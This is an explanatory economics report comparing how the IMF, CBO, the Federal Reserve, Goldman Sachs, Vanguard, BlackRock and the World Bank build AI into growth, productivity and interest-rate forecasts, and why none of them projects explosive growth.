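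The range has also been very stable. Its upper end was already in the April 2024 *Outlook*. The IMF gave the full range in its October 2025 *Outlook* and used it again in January and April 2026. Over those six months, it raised and then lowered its forecast for 2026 but left the medium-term range unchanged. The range runs from almost nothing to a return to the growth of the 2000s, so the IMF can receive a good deal of news without needing to revise it.

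Faster American productivity growth did not lead the IMF to raise its medium-term forecasts. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since 2020, compared with 1.5% from 2009 to 2019. The IMF found that productivity had grown faster in sectors using more AI, but that this explained little of the national improvement. It listed other possible causes, including labour-saving investment during the pandemic's staff shortages, remote work and a wave of new businesses. It forecasts that US productivity growth will gradually fade to historical norms. If AI caused some of the improvement, the baseline includes that contribution at first but assumes that it will fade too.

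Other data support the IMF's caution. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Phil Luck's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a measure of TFP from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. This measure excludes growth that comes from working existing staff and machines harder, which can be mistaken for technological progress. By this measure, American TFP grew by just 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. A single year of TFP data is noisy and statisticians often revise it, so the figure can't rule out a gain from AI, but it gave forecasters no reason to include one.

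By October 2026 the IMF expected growth of 3.4% in 2027 and still called medium-term prospects "lackluster", according to Business Standard. The IMF wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand would lead to faster productivity growth. Meanwhile the spending was adding to inflation and financial risk, and the IMF estimated what a fall in AI share prices would cost the world economy.

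The IMF also publishes ranges of uncertainty around its forecasts, which its economists produce by running shocks recovered from historical data through a model many times. For the April 2026 edition, they gave extra weight to years with bad shocks, especially the oil crises of the 1970s, and estimated a 25% chance that world growth in 2026 would fall below 2%. This method is a sensible way to estimate the risk of another oil crisis, but it is of very little use for estimating the chance of a kind of growth that no year in the data contains.

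### How CBO gets to 0.1 points

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gave no growth figure in its first report on AI, in December 2024. By January 2026 it had included AI in its forecast, and it expected growth of 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028 (CBO 2026). Its February outlook extended the forecast to 2036, with growth still averaging 1.8% a year and an AI boost of 0.1 percentage points, according to *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

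The number enters through a standard piece of growth theory. CBO (2025) explained in a presentation that it projects potential output with a Solow-type growth model, named after the economist Robert Solow. In its textbook form the model says:

growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour)

CBO projects each part of the equation separately. Demographers' forecasts of births, deaths and migration help determine the labour force, and investment determines the stock of capital. Nothing else in the equation determines TFP, so the forecaster has to supply a path for it. CBO supplies one for the nonfarm business sector and adds the AI boost to that path.

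Once firms have added capital, the boost to GDP growth is also roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Without AI, growth would average about 1.7% from 2027 to 2036 instead of 1.8%.

CBO's model converts the 0.1 points into GDP but doesn't test the figure, which rests on CBO's judgement about how quickly firms will adopt generative AI and how much they will gain from it. The figure is close to the 0.07 points that Acemoglu got from his four inputs, and less than half the bottom of the OECD economists' 2024 range. If CBO had put in 0.6 points, the top of that range, and changed nothing else, the model would have produced growth of around 2.3% a year.

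The administration forecasts growth of 3.0% a year, about 1.2 points more than CBO does. For AI alone to close that gap, it would have to add roughly 1.3 points a year to TFP growth, thirteen times CBO's figure and well above the OECD economists' maximum of 0.9. The White House has other reasons for its optimism, such as its tax and regulatory policies, so its 3.0% shouldn't be taken as an AI forecast.

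Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that CBO's small estimate undercut one of the administration's main arguments for lower interest rates, that productivity gains from AI leave room to cut them. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had also adopted this argument. CBO instead projects that rates will stay above their average of the past decade, partly because of higher federal debt and partly because productivity will grow faster than it did then. Faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable, so firms want to borrow more to invest, which pushes rates up.

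### What offset the AI boost

The AI boost is not visible in CBO's headline growth rates. CBO projected about the same growth for the later years in February 2026 as in January 2025 because, it explains, some changes raised economic activity and others lowered it. Bove reports that CBO had cut its forecast of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million people and described AI as an offsetting factor.

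The two revisions are of similar size. If three quarters of the missing 2.4 million people would have been working, the American labour force of about 170 million is about 1% smaller. Labour receives about two thirds of national income, so this lowers output by roughly 0.7%, compared with the 1% that AI adds. The calculation is rough and ignores which jobs the missing workers would have done, but it shows that a forecast can stay flat because two revisions have cancelled out. The headline rate is therefore a poor guide to whether forecasters have changed their minds about AI.

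In November 2025 the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which prepares the official forecasts for the British budget, lowered its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Any allowance it made for AI was too small to outweigh the poor record of British productivity since the financial crisis. The OBR has repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity that didn't happen, so it has good reason to be careful about forecasting another.

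CBO listed growth from AI among the key uncertainties in its February forecast, according to Bove. It estimates about a two-thirds chance that real GDP growth in 2026 will fall between 0.5% and 3.9%. That range is 3.4 percentage points wide, or 34 times the 0.1 points a year that CBO expects AI to add. Errors partly cancel over a decade, so the comparison overstates the uncertainty in the ten-year average, but a year or two of GDP data won't show whether the 0.1-point estimate was right.

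All the alternative scenarios that CBO (2026) published in April make the deficit larger. Faster productivity growth would normally raise tax revenue and shrink the deficit, so these scenarios leave out the case in which AI raises productivity more than expected. That is a reasonable choice for a budget office, because its readers in Congress mostly need to know what could go wrong.

### Revisions and the progress of AI

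AI systems improved a great deal while these estimates stayed the same. The usage data that Adhikari analysed suggest far larger time savings than the early experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate, though some of the difference comes from different measurement methods.

The institutions may still have been right to leave their medium-term estimates unchanged, because a better AI system raises GDP only when firms adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Mint reports that in October 2026 the IMF still saw AI investment running ahead of any widespread gain in productivity. But the IMF's unchanged range is only weak evidence that the institutions were right. The IMF had published the range by October 2025 and reused it in April 2026, so it is unlikely to reflect a careful assessment of the systems that companies released in between.

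## How do central banks build AI into their forecasts?

Central banks forecast the economy to set interest rates. Changes in rates take a year or two to fully affect prices, so the banks mostly need to know where inflation is heading over that time. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the European Central Bank and the Bank of England all publish forecasts of growth and inflation that run about three years ahead, whereas CBO's run for ten. Over three years, AI affects the economy mostly through spending on data centres and much less through higher productivity.

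Central banks also estimate potential growth and the neutral interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Economists can't observe either one directly, so they infer both largely from past output and inflation.

### Why the 2030s hardly enter the forecast

If the Fed's economists knew for certain that AI would add a percentage point a year to growth from 2032, their estimate of what the economy can produce in 2028 would not change. They would have years to adjust interest rates before the extra output arrived. The news would affect the economy in 2028 only through what people did in advance, such as building data centres or borrowing against shares that had risen in value. Forecasters can see the spending on data centres in the investment figures.

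Assuming higher productivity before it appears is also risky. If a central bank raises its estimate of potential growth by half a percentage point a year and the gain never comes, after three years it will think the economy can produce about 1.5% more than it can. It will then keep interest rates too low, and inflation will rise. If it ignores a gain that does come, it will keep rates too high and cause unemployment that could have been avoided.

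Knowing how capable AI will become would do little to settle disagreement about American growth in 2030. In a study by Karger and colleagues, cited by the economics blog Money and Banking, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in growth forecasts, about 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI would be.

### The Fed's projections

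Each quarter, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, project the "most likely outcomes" for the current year, the next two years and the longer run, as The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, June 2026* (2026) explains. The longer-run figure is the rate to which a policymaker expects growth to converge without new shocks. It is the closest thing the Fed publishes to a view of growth in the 2030s, but a future leap in AI would arguably count as a new shock, which the figure excludes.

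The FOMC's median longer-run growth projection was 1.8% from December 2024 to December 2025, according to FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Growth Rate* (2025), and rose to 2.0% in March 2026, according to Newsquawk's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections*. Yardeni Research gives the same 2.0% for June. The increase is twice the 0.1 points that CBO attributes to AI, but the projections don't show how much of it, if any, comes from AI. The increase also only returned the median to its level in 2015, long before generative AI.

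FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Growth Rate* (2026) gives the midpoint between the highest and lowest longer-run growth projections, which was 2.1% in June 2026. If one policymaker had projected 10%, the midpoint would have been close to 6%, so nobody on the committee submitted anything near explosive growth as the most likely outcome.

The short-term projections changed much more, mostly because of inflation. The table gives the medians for 2026. The September figures come from *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026). Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in the spring, does not submit projections of his own.

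| Projection made in | Growth in 2026 | Inflation in 2026 | Fed's interest rate at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| June 2026 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| September 2026 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

Over six months, the projected interest rate rose by 0.7 percentage points, while the growth forecast hardly changed. Inflation was so far from the 2% target that a possible tenth of a point from AI was not going to dominate the committee's discussions.

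Central banks have discussed AI more in their research and speeches than in their projections. A Fed Board staff paper by Carollo and colleagues found small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and Dallas Fed economists thought an extra 0.3 points a year reasonable. *The AI Moment* (Daly, 2026) and *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* (Cook, 2026) both addressed AI and productivity in February. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks but sets no interest rates, and elsewhere have studied adoption by European firms. Barhoumi and colleagues cite that study as early evidence of gains at individual firms, though adoption remains uneven. Gains at the first firms to adopt AI do not yet amount to a change in a whole economy's potential growth.

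### Warsh's case for lower rates

Before he became chairman, Warsh argued that AI would let the Fed cut interest rates. In a newspaper article in late 2025, he called AI a "significant disinflationary force", as quoted in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). According to the Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates*, he thought the Fed might have to cut before the productivity gains showed up in the data.

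Growth in total spending roughly equals growth in output plus inflation. If spending grows by 5% a year and the economy can produce 2% more each year, inflation will be about 3%. If AI lets the economy produce 3% more each year and spending still grows by 5%, inflation falls to about 2% without higher interest rates. A central bank that failed to notice the change would keep rates higher than it needed to.

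The recent pickup in American productivity growth lends this some support, but it began before most companies had adopted AI. According to IANS's *US Federal Reserve Chairman warns artificial intelligence boom could displace workers*, Warsh himself said in November that productivity growth had not yet shown a definitive, lasting upward shift.

His supporters also point to the 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan recognised a productivity boom early. But Greenspan's Fed held off raising rates, which "wasn’t an argument for cutting", as the economist Michael Pearce put it in Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates* (2026).

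### The neutral-rate reply

Warsh's arithmetic works only if spending stays on its old path while capacity grows. Several of his colleagues think spending would rise too. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said in February that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates", according to Bloomberg's *Fed Officials Say AI Productivity Boost Could Raise Neutral Rate* (2026). Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, made a similar case that month and repeated it in November, when he said that permanently faster productivity growth could make firms want to invest more and so raise interest rates, as reported by Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. In steps, the reasoning goes like this:

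1. Firms expect AI to make new equipment more profitable, so they want to borrow more to buy it.
2. Households that expect higher incomes, or whose shares have gone up, save less of what they earn now.
3. With more demand for loans and less saving to supply them, the interest rate that balances the two at full employment rises. That is the neutral rate.
4. If the central bank leaves its own rate unchanged, that rate is now lower relative to neutral, and spending grows faster than before. A cut would add to the stimulus.

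Fed policymakers put their policy rate at about 3.1% in the longer run, a rough estimate of the neutral rate. In the autumn of 2026 the actual policy rate was about 3.9%, or 0.8 percentage points higher. If AI raised the neutral rate to 4.1%, a policy rate of 3.9% would slightly stimulate the economy instead of restraining it.

A textbook formula shows how large the effect might be:

real neutral rate = impatience + θ × growth of income per head

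Impatience is people's preference for spending now rather than later. The symbol θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and economists often use values between 1 and 2. With those values, CBO's 0.1 points of extra growth would raise the neutral rate by 0.1 to 0.2 points, too little to matter for any single decision. Goldman's median of 1.5 extra points would raise it by 1.5 to 3 points. Warsh's argument also depends on size. An extra 0.1 points of capacity growth lowers inflation by only about 0.1 points, so the disagreement matters little on CBO's estimate.

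The reply also has weaknesses. Jefferson's argument was about permanently faster growth, and if AI raises output without permanently raising its growth rate, the neutral rate should fall back once the investment boom is over. In the scenarios that Barhoumi and colleagues describe, automation expands what the economy can produce, but displaced workers spend less, and prices could rise or fall. If most of the income gains go to wealthy owners of capital, who tend to save more of their income, that would also push the neutral rate down.

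Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, offered a way to reconcile the two positions, described in Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). He argued that a central bank can keep rates lower if a productivity boom takes people by surprise, as in 1995, but may need higher rates if everyone expects it and share prices already reflect it, as in 1999. By this test, 2026 looks much more like 1999. Companies have been investing heavily for gains they expect later, and in his October press conference statement Warsh described capital spending as a historically high share of GDP.

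The Fed voted unanimously in September 2026 to raise its rate for the first time in three years. Warsh attributed the increase to a stronger economy, persistent inflation and geopolitical risks, and said that estimates of the neutral rate, which are disputed, had no operational effect on the Fed's decisions, according to Anews' *Strong economy, sticky inflation, geopolitical risks drove Fed rate hike* (2026).

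By then the demand for chips, electricity and copper was pushing prices up. In October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh Pits AI Benefits Against Economic Disruption*, Warsh acknowledged that AI was raising demand well before it raised supply, which concedes his critics' point about timing. Later that month he still maintained that productivity gains might let the economy grow faster without inflation, according to Business Today's *US Fed holds interest rates steady, plans reduced rate setting meetings*. Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy* reports that by mid-November investors widely expected another interest rate increase in December.

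### A 5% chance of explosive growth

Suppose the Fed's policymakers believed there was a 5% chance of 30% growth and a 95% chance of 2%. Their published projections, like CBO's baseline, would hardly change. If the Fed published averages instead, the figure would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. That is higher than the White House's forecast, but nobody would expect growth of 3.4%, and a policy designed for it would suit neither 2% growth nor 30%. A short forecast horizon would shrink the effect further. If the 5% chance were spread evenly over ten years, the chance of 30% growth starting within a three-year forecast would be only about 1.5%.

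The neutral rate depends on what savers and borrowers believe, so it would not move if only the Fed thought explosive growth was possible. If the public thought so too, the effect could be noticeable. In the textbook formula with no impatience and θ equal to 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. People who are sure their income will grow by 2% next year then want a real return of 2% on a safe loan. If they see a 5% chance of 30% growth, they want about 3.1%, because a repayment would be worth less to them if they were that much richer. If the explosion might come in 2034 instead, the formula raises the return on lending over that year, so long-term rates would rise well before the overnight rate that the Fed controls. Barhoumi and colleagues see limited evidence in current real interest rates that markets expect extremely rapid growth soon.

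Raising rates today because of a 5% chance of explosive growth would be hard to justify. It would certainly slow the economy, and there is a 95% chance that it would do so needlessly. The Fed can also change its rate at any meeting, so it has good reason to wait for evidence. Waiting works less well if growth does take off, because rates act with a lag. If output grew 30% a year, it would rise by 69% during a two-year lag.

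A central bank could do more to adapt how it measures the economy than to adjust its interest rate. Barhoumi and colleagues point out that unemployment becomes a poor guide to spare capacity once human workers are a small part of production, and that large changes in relative prices make inflation harder to read. The Fed, which has a legal duty to pursue full employment, would need other measures of whether the economy was overheating. It could also test whether banks would survive a sharp rise in long-term rates. Higher rates would also strain the US government's budget. Lawder and Cowan report that the Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to reach 120% of GDP in 2036. Each extra percentage point on the average interest rate on that debt would then cost the government about 1.2% of GDP a year, possibly before any of the extra growth had arrived.

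The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* argues that estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ by as much as roughly a factor of ten, and that it is unwise to base policy on any one of them. This is a good objection to cutting rates based on a forecast, as Warsh once proposed. It is a weaker objection to scenarios, which don't require the Fed to pick one estimate. Leaving AI out of a forecast is also a choice of estimate, because it amounts to assuming that AI has no effect on productivity.

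Fed staff have begun to model three scenarios, which Warsh outlined in November and called illustrative. In one, workers and owners share the gains from AI; in another, automation raises unemployment even as growth improves; and in the third, AI disappoints investors and the economy slows. In the best case, growth is "persistently above its long-run average" (Reuters, *US Fed’s Warsh says emerging technologies to have ‘significant impact’*), which could describe 2.5% as well as 30%. The Fed's task force on AI, due to report by the end of 2026, could narrow that down. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic, is one of its three leaders (Federal Reserve, *Productivity and Jobs*, 2026). Economists use his models of how research produces growth to study whether automated research could make growth explode.

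## What have investment banks and asset managers forecast?

Investment banks and asset managers advise clients who invest for decades, so they publish longer-range views of growth than central banks do. Goldman Sachs, Vanguard and BlackRock have each described a scenario where AI lifts American growth to about 3% a year or more, while the CBO expects 1.8%. Even Goldman's most favourable case works out at about 5% a year, a sixth of the threshold for explosive growth.

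### Goldman's 7%

The best-known private estimate comes from Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, who estimated in March 2023 that generative AI could eventually raise world GDP by 7%, or almost $7 trillion a year. They started from their estimate for the United States and adjusted it for the mix of industries in other countries, assuming that AI would do nothing for farming in emerging economies. On these assumptions, AI could do 18% of the world's work, compared with a quarter of American work, and labour productivity across the countries Goldman covers would grow 1.4 percentage points a year faster for ten years.

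These two results are hard to reconcile. An extra 1.4 points a year compounds to about 15% after a decade, about twice the 7%, which works out to only about 0.7 points a year. Hatzius and colleagues expected emerging economies to benefit later, which may explain part of the difference, but they don't show how they got from one figure to the other.

The ten years start with widespread adoption, not in 2023, but this condition is often left out. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, a summary on the bank's website, introduces the gain as one "over a 10-year period". Goldman Sachs' *AI investment forecast to approach 200 billion globally by 2025* more precisely places it in the decade "following widespread usage".

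Hatzius and colleagues based this condition on the histories of the electric motor and the personal computer. American productivity growth picked up about 20 years after each was invented, by which time roughly half of businesses had adopted it, and was about 1.5 percentage points a year faster over the next ten years. If generative AI followed the same timetable, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the decade of faster growth that Goldman forecast would begin in the early 2040s. The economists thought it might begin sooner because people can use the new systems in ordinary language. Either way, weak productivity figures in 2024 or 2025 don't count against the estimate.

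The central forecast is ordinary by historical standards. In that forecast, AI would have the same effect as the electric motor or the personal computer, raising American productivity growth from a recent 1.5% a year to about 3%.

Goldman's range of 0.3 to 3.0 points comes from changing one assumption at a time. Besides the difficulty of the tasks AI can handle, the economists varied how many workers it replaces. If it replaces nobody, the boost falls only to 1.2 points, since people still get more done in the jobs they have. If it replaces many more workers than expected, the boost rises to 2.4 points. Spreading the gains over 30 years cuts the boost to 0.5 points. Hatzius and colleagues call these scenarios plausible but give no probabilities. At the top of the range, output per worker would grow by about 4.5% a year, and a slowly growing workforce would bring GDP growth to around 5%.

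### Goldman's forecasts since 2023

Goldman added AI to its baseline in October 2023, after leaving it out for only seven months. Its economists raised their forecast of American growth by 0.1 percentage points for 2027, rising to 0.4 points for 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman lifts US, global long-term growth forecasts on AI boost* (2023). The new forecasts were 2.0% for 2027 and 2.3% for 2034. Without AI, both would be 1.9%, so AI accounts for all of the acceleration between those years.

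Goldman Sachs expects other countries to benefit less from AI, and later. By 2034, it expects AI to add an average of 0.3 percentage points to growth in other developed economies and 0.2 points in the more advanced emerging ones. The boost in these countries would not exceed 0.1 points until between 2028 and 2032, as The National (2023) reported.

If the American boost rises steadily between 2027 and 2034, it adds up to about 2% of GDP. Goldman's best-known estimate is fifteen times CBO's, but the total in its baseline forecast is only about twice CBO's. Part of the gap between 0.4 and 1.5 points is probably due to timing. If companies are still adopting AI in 2034, most of the gain will come after the forecast ends.

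In June 2024 Goldman published a report for clients on whether the spending on generative AI would pay off. Its contributors included doubters such as Acemoglu and Jim Covello, the bank's own head of global equity research. Covello thought the technology was too expensive for what it could do. His objection concerned the return to investors, which can be poor even when the economy gains a great deal, as it was for many shareholders in nineteenth-century railways.

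In Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Joseph Briggs, who wrote the 2023 report with Devesh Kodnani, said the early signs of future productivity gains looked "very, very positive". But he didn't expect a large effect until more companies used AI in their regular work.

By October 2025 Goldman Sachs put US potential growth at about 2.1% a year for 2025 to 2029 (*What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?*, 2025). That matches CBO's figure, but CBO expects potential growth to slow after 2030, while Goldman expects AI to speed it up. Most of their disagreement about AI is therefore about years for which there are no data yet.

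Goldman Sachs' *Forecasts for the world's biggest economies in 2026* also puts American growth above the consensus, at 2.8% against 2.2%. It gives the fading drag from tariffs as a key reason, and AI is not the main one.

Fortune (2026) reported that, as of March 2026, Goldman still found no widespread productivity gains from AI. Analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $667 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025, yet Goldman thought AI spending would add very little to GDP growth on balance. The IMF's estimate of about half a percentage point is much higher, but it is for 2025, and such estimates depend heavily on how economists treat imported equipment.

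Three years earlier, Hatzius and colleagues had suggested that American investment in AI might approach 1% of GDP by 2030. The $667 billion is about 2% of American GDP. The comparison is loose, because some of that money goes abroad or pays for things other than AI, but spending is clearly well above what the bank first expected. Goldman's forecast of AI's effect on work has barely changed. It expects AI to displace 6% to 7% of American workers in the long run, compared with 7% in the 2023 report.

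### Vanguard's odds

Vanguard, one of the world's largest asset managers, is more optimistic than Goldman about the next few years. Vanguard's *Economic and market outlook for 2026* (2025) assigns probabilities to three scenarios for AI.

Vanguard's most likely scenario, with a 60% probability, is that AI becomes a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through every sector and prompts further inventions. American growth would then average roughly 3% a year from 2028 to 2035, compared with 2.4% over the past five years. After eight years GDP would be nearly 5% higher than if growth had stayed at 2.4%. This would require AI to assist with about 30% of all working hours by 2035, up from Vanguard's current estimate of 12%. The firm calls that feasible but far from certain.

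In the second scenario, which has a 30% probability, AI disappoints and the United States could face another period of weak growth like the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

Vanguard assigns the remaining 10% to a stronger transformation than it expects. Explosive growth could appear in this scenario, but the scenario table gives no GDP growth rate for it. The table lists company earnings growth of 8% or more a year, compared with 6% to 8% in the central scenario. Earnings could grow somewhat faster than the economy for a while, and these figures suggest a stronger boom than in the central scenario but nothing close to 30% growth.

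Vanguard sees an 80% chance that growth over the next five years will differ from the consensus, because it expects AI either to succeed and raise growth or to fail and leave an ageing, indebted economy without help. Most forecasters instead treat the consensus as the most likely outcome and larger departures from it as less and less likely. An earlier version of Vanguard's forecast, in Professional Adviser's *AI and demographics*, an article that Vanguard sponsored, gave a 45–55% chance of an AI-led surge, 30–40% of disappointment and 10–20% of a future like the recent past. The two sets of scenarios don't match exactly, but Vanguard has evidently become more confident in AI.

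Vanguard became more confident again in 2026. In its December outlook, it had said that the economy could "eventually" grow by 3%. Six months later, two of its economists, Saleheen and Ferreira (2026), forecast 3% growth from the last quarter of 2026 to the last quarter of 2027. They called this a structural transformation and noted that AI investment was higher than in late 2025 and higher than they had predicted.

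That evidence supports the forecast for 2027 better than the word "structural". In a video that Vanguard (2026) published in July, its global chief economist, Joe Davis, attributed the faster growth in 2027 mostly to accelerating AI investment. Saleheen and Ferreira expect strong investment to continue for another year or two, and think that broad productivity gains will take a few years to arrive. Growth of 3% in 2027 could therefore come almost entirely from building data centres. The forecast for 2028 to 2035 also depends on the productivity gains, so it could be wrong even if the 2027 forecast is right.

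### BlackRock and the innovation loop

BlackRock, the largest asset manager, comes closest of the three to the argument for explosive growth. BlackRock Investment Institute's *2026 Global Outlook* (2025) starts from the long American trend of about 2% a year and argues that breaking out of it has become "conceivable for the first time", because AI might speed up innovation itself. In outline:

1. AI systems begin to generate, test and improve new ideas on their own.
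2. Discoveries in fields such as materials, drugs and computing come faster.
3. Some of those discoveries improve the process of discovery, so innovation keeps accelerating.

This is the automated-research loop from models of explosive growth. BlackRock calls the loop key to a breakout but says it doesn't know whether one will happen. It is watching for early signs, such as a surge in new patents.

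BlackRock supposes that AI adds only 1.5 percentage points to annual US growth, bringing it to about 3.5%. It uses this figure to check whether AI companies' investment plans make sense. Outside estimates of worldwide AI investment through 2030 run from $5 trillion to $8 trillion, and BlackRock asks where the revenue to justify the upper end could come from. It calculates that the extra growth would bring businesses across the economy another $1.1 trillion in revenue a year, which could be enough when added to the revenue analysts already expect.

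BlackRock thus uses the 1.5 points as an input to a calculation about investment returns and doesn't derive them from the loop. If innovation kept accelerating in such a loop, growth would rise year after year, at least until some bottleneck stopped it. A constant boost of 1.5 points looks more like the effect of an earlier technology such as the electric motor.

A chart in the slides that accompany the outlook supports the same conclusion. BlackRock Investment Institute plots a "potential AI productivity boom" against its base case to show how faster growth would ease the burden of government debt. The chart covers nominal growth only from 2% to 6%, so with inflation at 2%, the highest real growth it shows is about 4%.

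BlackRock considers energy the most binding constraint on AI at present, as data centres could use the equivalent of 15% to 20% of current American electricity demand by 2030. If growth stays below 2%, investment on the planned scale would also have to crowd out other spending and might cause much higher inflation. Six months later, BlackRock's *2026 Midyear Global Outlook* (2026) still treated whether AI could push American growth above its trend as an open question, while Vanguard had changed its expected timing from "eventually" to the following year.

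Of these forecasts, BlackRock's loop comes closest to human-level AI, because an AI that conducts research on its own would match or exceed people in at least one demanding occupation. Goldman's strongest office-work scenario excludes the hardest tasks, and Vanguard defines its 10% case by economic results rather than by what AI can do.

### Private and official figures

The table sets out the main forecasts. Points are percentage points a year.

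| Institution and date | Period | Main figure | Most favourable case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs), March 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 points more US labour productivity growth | About 3 points more, if AI handles much harder tasks | None given |
| Advisor Perspectives on Goldman Sachs, October 2023 | To 2034 | US growth of 2.3% in 2034, including 0.4 points from AI | Baseline only | None given |
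| Vanguard, December 2025 | 2028 to 2035 | US growth of about 3% | Stronger transformation, with no GDP growth rate | 60% for the main figure, 10% for the favourable case |
| Saleheen and Ferreira (Vanguard), June 2026 | 2027 | US growth of 3% | Baseline only | None given |
| BlackRock Investment Institute, December 2025 | Through 2030 | 1.5 points on top of a 2% trend | The same supposition | "Conceivable" |

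The private figures are higher than the official ones, but how much higher depends on which documents one compares. Goldman's baseline boost of 0.4 points for the United States in 2034 is four times CBO's, but it is in the middle of the IMF's range for the world. Vanguard forecasts 3% growth, the same as the White House. Goldman's 1.5 points of labour productivity growth is only slightly above the OECD economists' highest estimate.

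The forecasts differ most in their highest estimates. Goldman's most favourable case adds about 3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, more than twice the OECD economists' maximum. That boost would last a decade and leave output per worker about a third higher than without AI, a gain that explosive growth would produce in little more than a year.

Goldman, Vanguard and BlackRock all compare AI with earlier technologies. Goldman's central estimate equals the boost that followed the electric motor and the personal computer, Vanguard compares current AI investment with investment in railways and telecommunications, and BlackRock asks whether AI can beat a trend that electricity could not. History is a sensible guide to how fast companies adopt new tools and how long the gains take to show up in the statistics. But no earlier technology could do research by itself, so forecasts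 based on these comparisons tend to produce growth rates similar to past ones.

This section covers only three firms, and others may have published bolder forecasts. These firms have commercial reasons for optimism, since investment banks earn fees from financing data centres and asset managers earn more when clients invest more. Goldman's 2023 report includes a standard notice that its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking. But it is easy to exaggerate the influence of these interests. Goldman's economists at first left their own estimate out of their baseline forecast, and Vanguard forecasts both an AI boom and poor long-term returns on American shares.

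## How far do the upper scenarios go, and which documents went beyond them?

The World Bank also relies on history for its most favourable AI scenario. In a June 2026 box in the bank's *Global Economic Prospects*, Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm considered what would happen if AI raised global productivity growth to the fastest rate any economy has achieved over ten years. Productivity would grow by about 2.7% a year, more than three times as fast as in their baseline. World output would then grow by roughly 4% a year, about a seventh of the threshold for explosive growth.

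A few documents published by the IMF and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas went further and considered AI that can do most or all human work. None gives a growth rate for that case.

### The World Bank's three scenarios

Kose and Stamm asked whether AI could reverse a long slowdown. The world's potential growth fell from 3.6% a year in the 2000s to 2.8% in the 2010s, and they expect about 2.2% in the 2020s. Slower TFP growth accounts for more than 40% of the decline. TFP grew by 1.4% a year in the 2000s and is on course for 0.8% this decade, and their baseline keeps it there through the 2030s.

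They then add three possible boosts from AI, each lasting from 2026 until 2039. The smallest is 0.6 percentage points a year, the midpoint of published estimates, which would return TFP growth to its rate in the 2000s. The next is 1 point, in line with optimistic estimates such as Goldman's. In their "transformative" scenario, AI adds 1.9 points, which raises TFP growth to the record rate of 2.7%.

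The table shows roughly how this would affect output. Like Kose and Stamm's own exercise, the calculation adds each gain in TFP directly to output growth. It also assumes that potential growth would otherwise stay at 2.2%.

| Scenario | TFP growth a year | World growth a year | Output in 2039 compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8% | 2.2% | – |
| Midpoint of estimates | 1.4% | 2.8% | About 9% higher |
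| Optimistic estimates | 1.8% | 3.2% | About 15% higher |
| "Transformative" | 2.7% | 4.1% | About 30% higher |

These assumptions are large by the standards of earlier technologies. The "transformative" boost is about twice the 0.9 points of annual TFP growth that Kose and Stamm credit to electricity in Europe. It would make the 2030s the strongest decade for world growth since the 1970s, and the world economy would double in about 17 years instead of 32. But explosive growth would produce the fourteen-year gain of 30% in one year.

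The rule behind the 2.7% excludes such growth because Kose and Stamm looked for the highest rate in the historical record, so their scenario can't exceed a rate some economy has already reached. Their figure would have been the same whether AI turned out to be a slightly better chatbot or a machine that could do every job. An economist who used this rule in 1750 would have searched the records of farming societies and ruled out most of the growth of the next two centuries.

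In other ways the rule is generous, because it takes one economy's best decade and extends it to the whole world for fourteen years. The fastest decades usually belong to countries catching up by adopting technology already in use elsewhere, which the world as a whole can't do. The rule is also easy to defend in an official publication, because anyone can check a historical record, whereas a figure of 10% would have needed a model to justify it.

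Kose and Stamm call all three scenarios upper-bound exercises because they give every group of countries the same productivity gain. That assumption is especially optimistic for low-income countries, where only one in four people used the internet in 2022. By mid-2025 these countries had less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity. The scenarios are upper bounds on how widely the gains spread, not on how capable AI might become.

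Growth could exceed these figures even under the Bank's other assumptions, because the exercise leaves out investment. Kose and Stamm list investment among the responses that could amplify or dampen the effect. With the Bank's conversion factor of 1.5, an extra 1.9 points of TFP growth would eventually add about 2.9 points to output growth, bringing world growth to about 5%. Kose and Stamm also note that the boldest projections depend on AI speeding up scientific discovery, which they list as a subject for further research but don't model in any of their scenarios.

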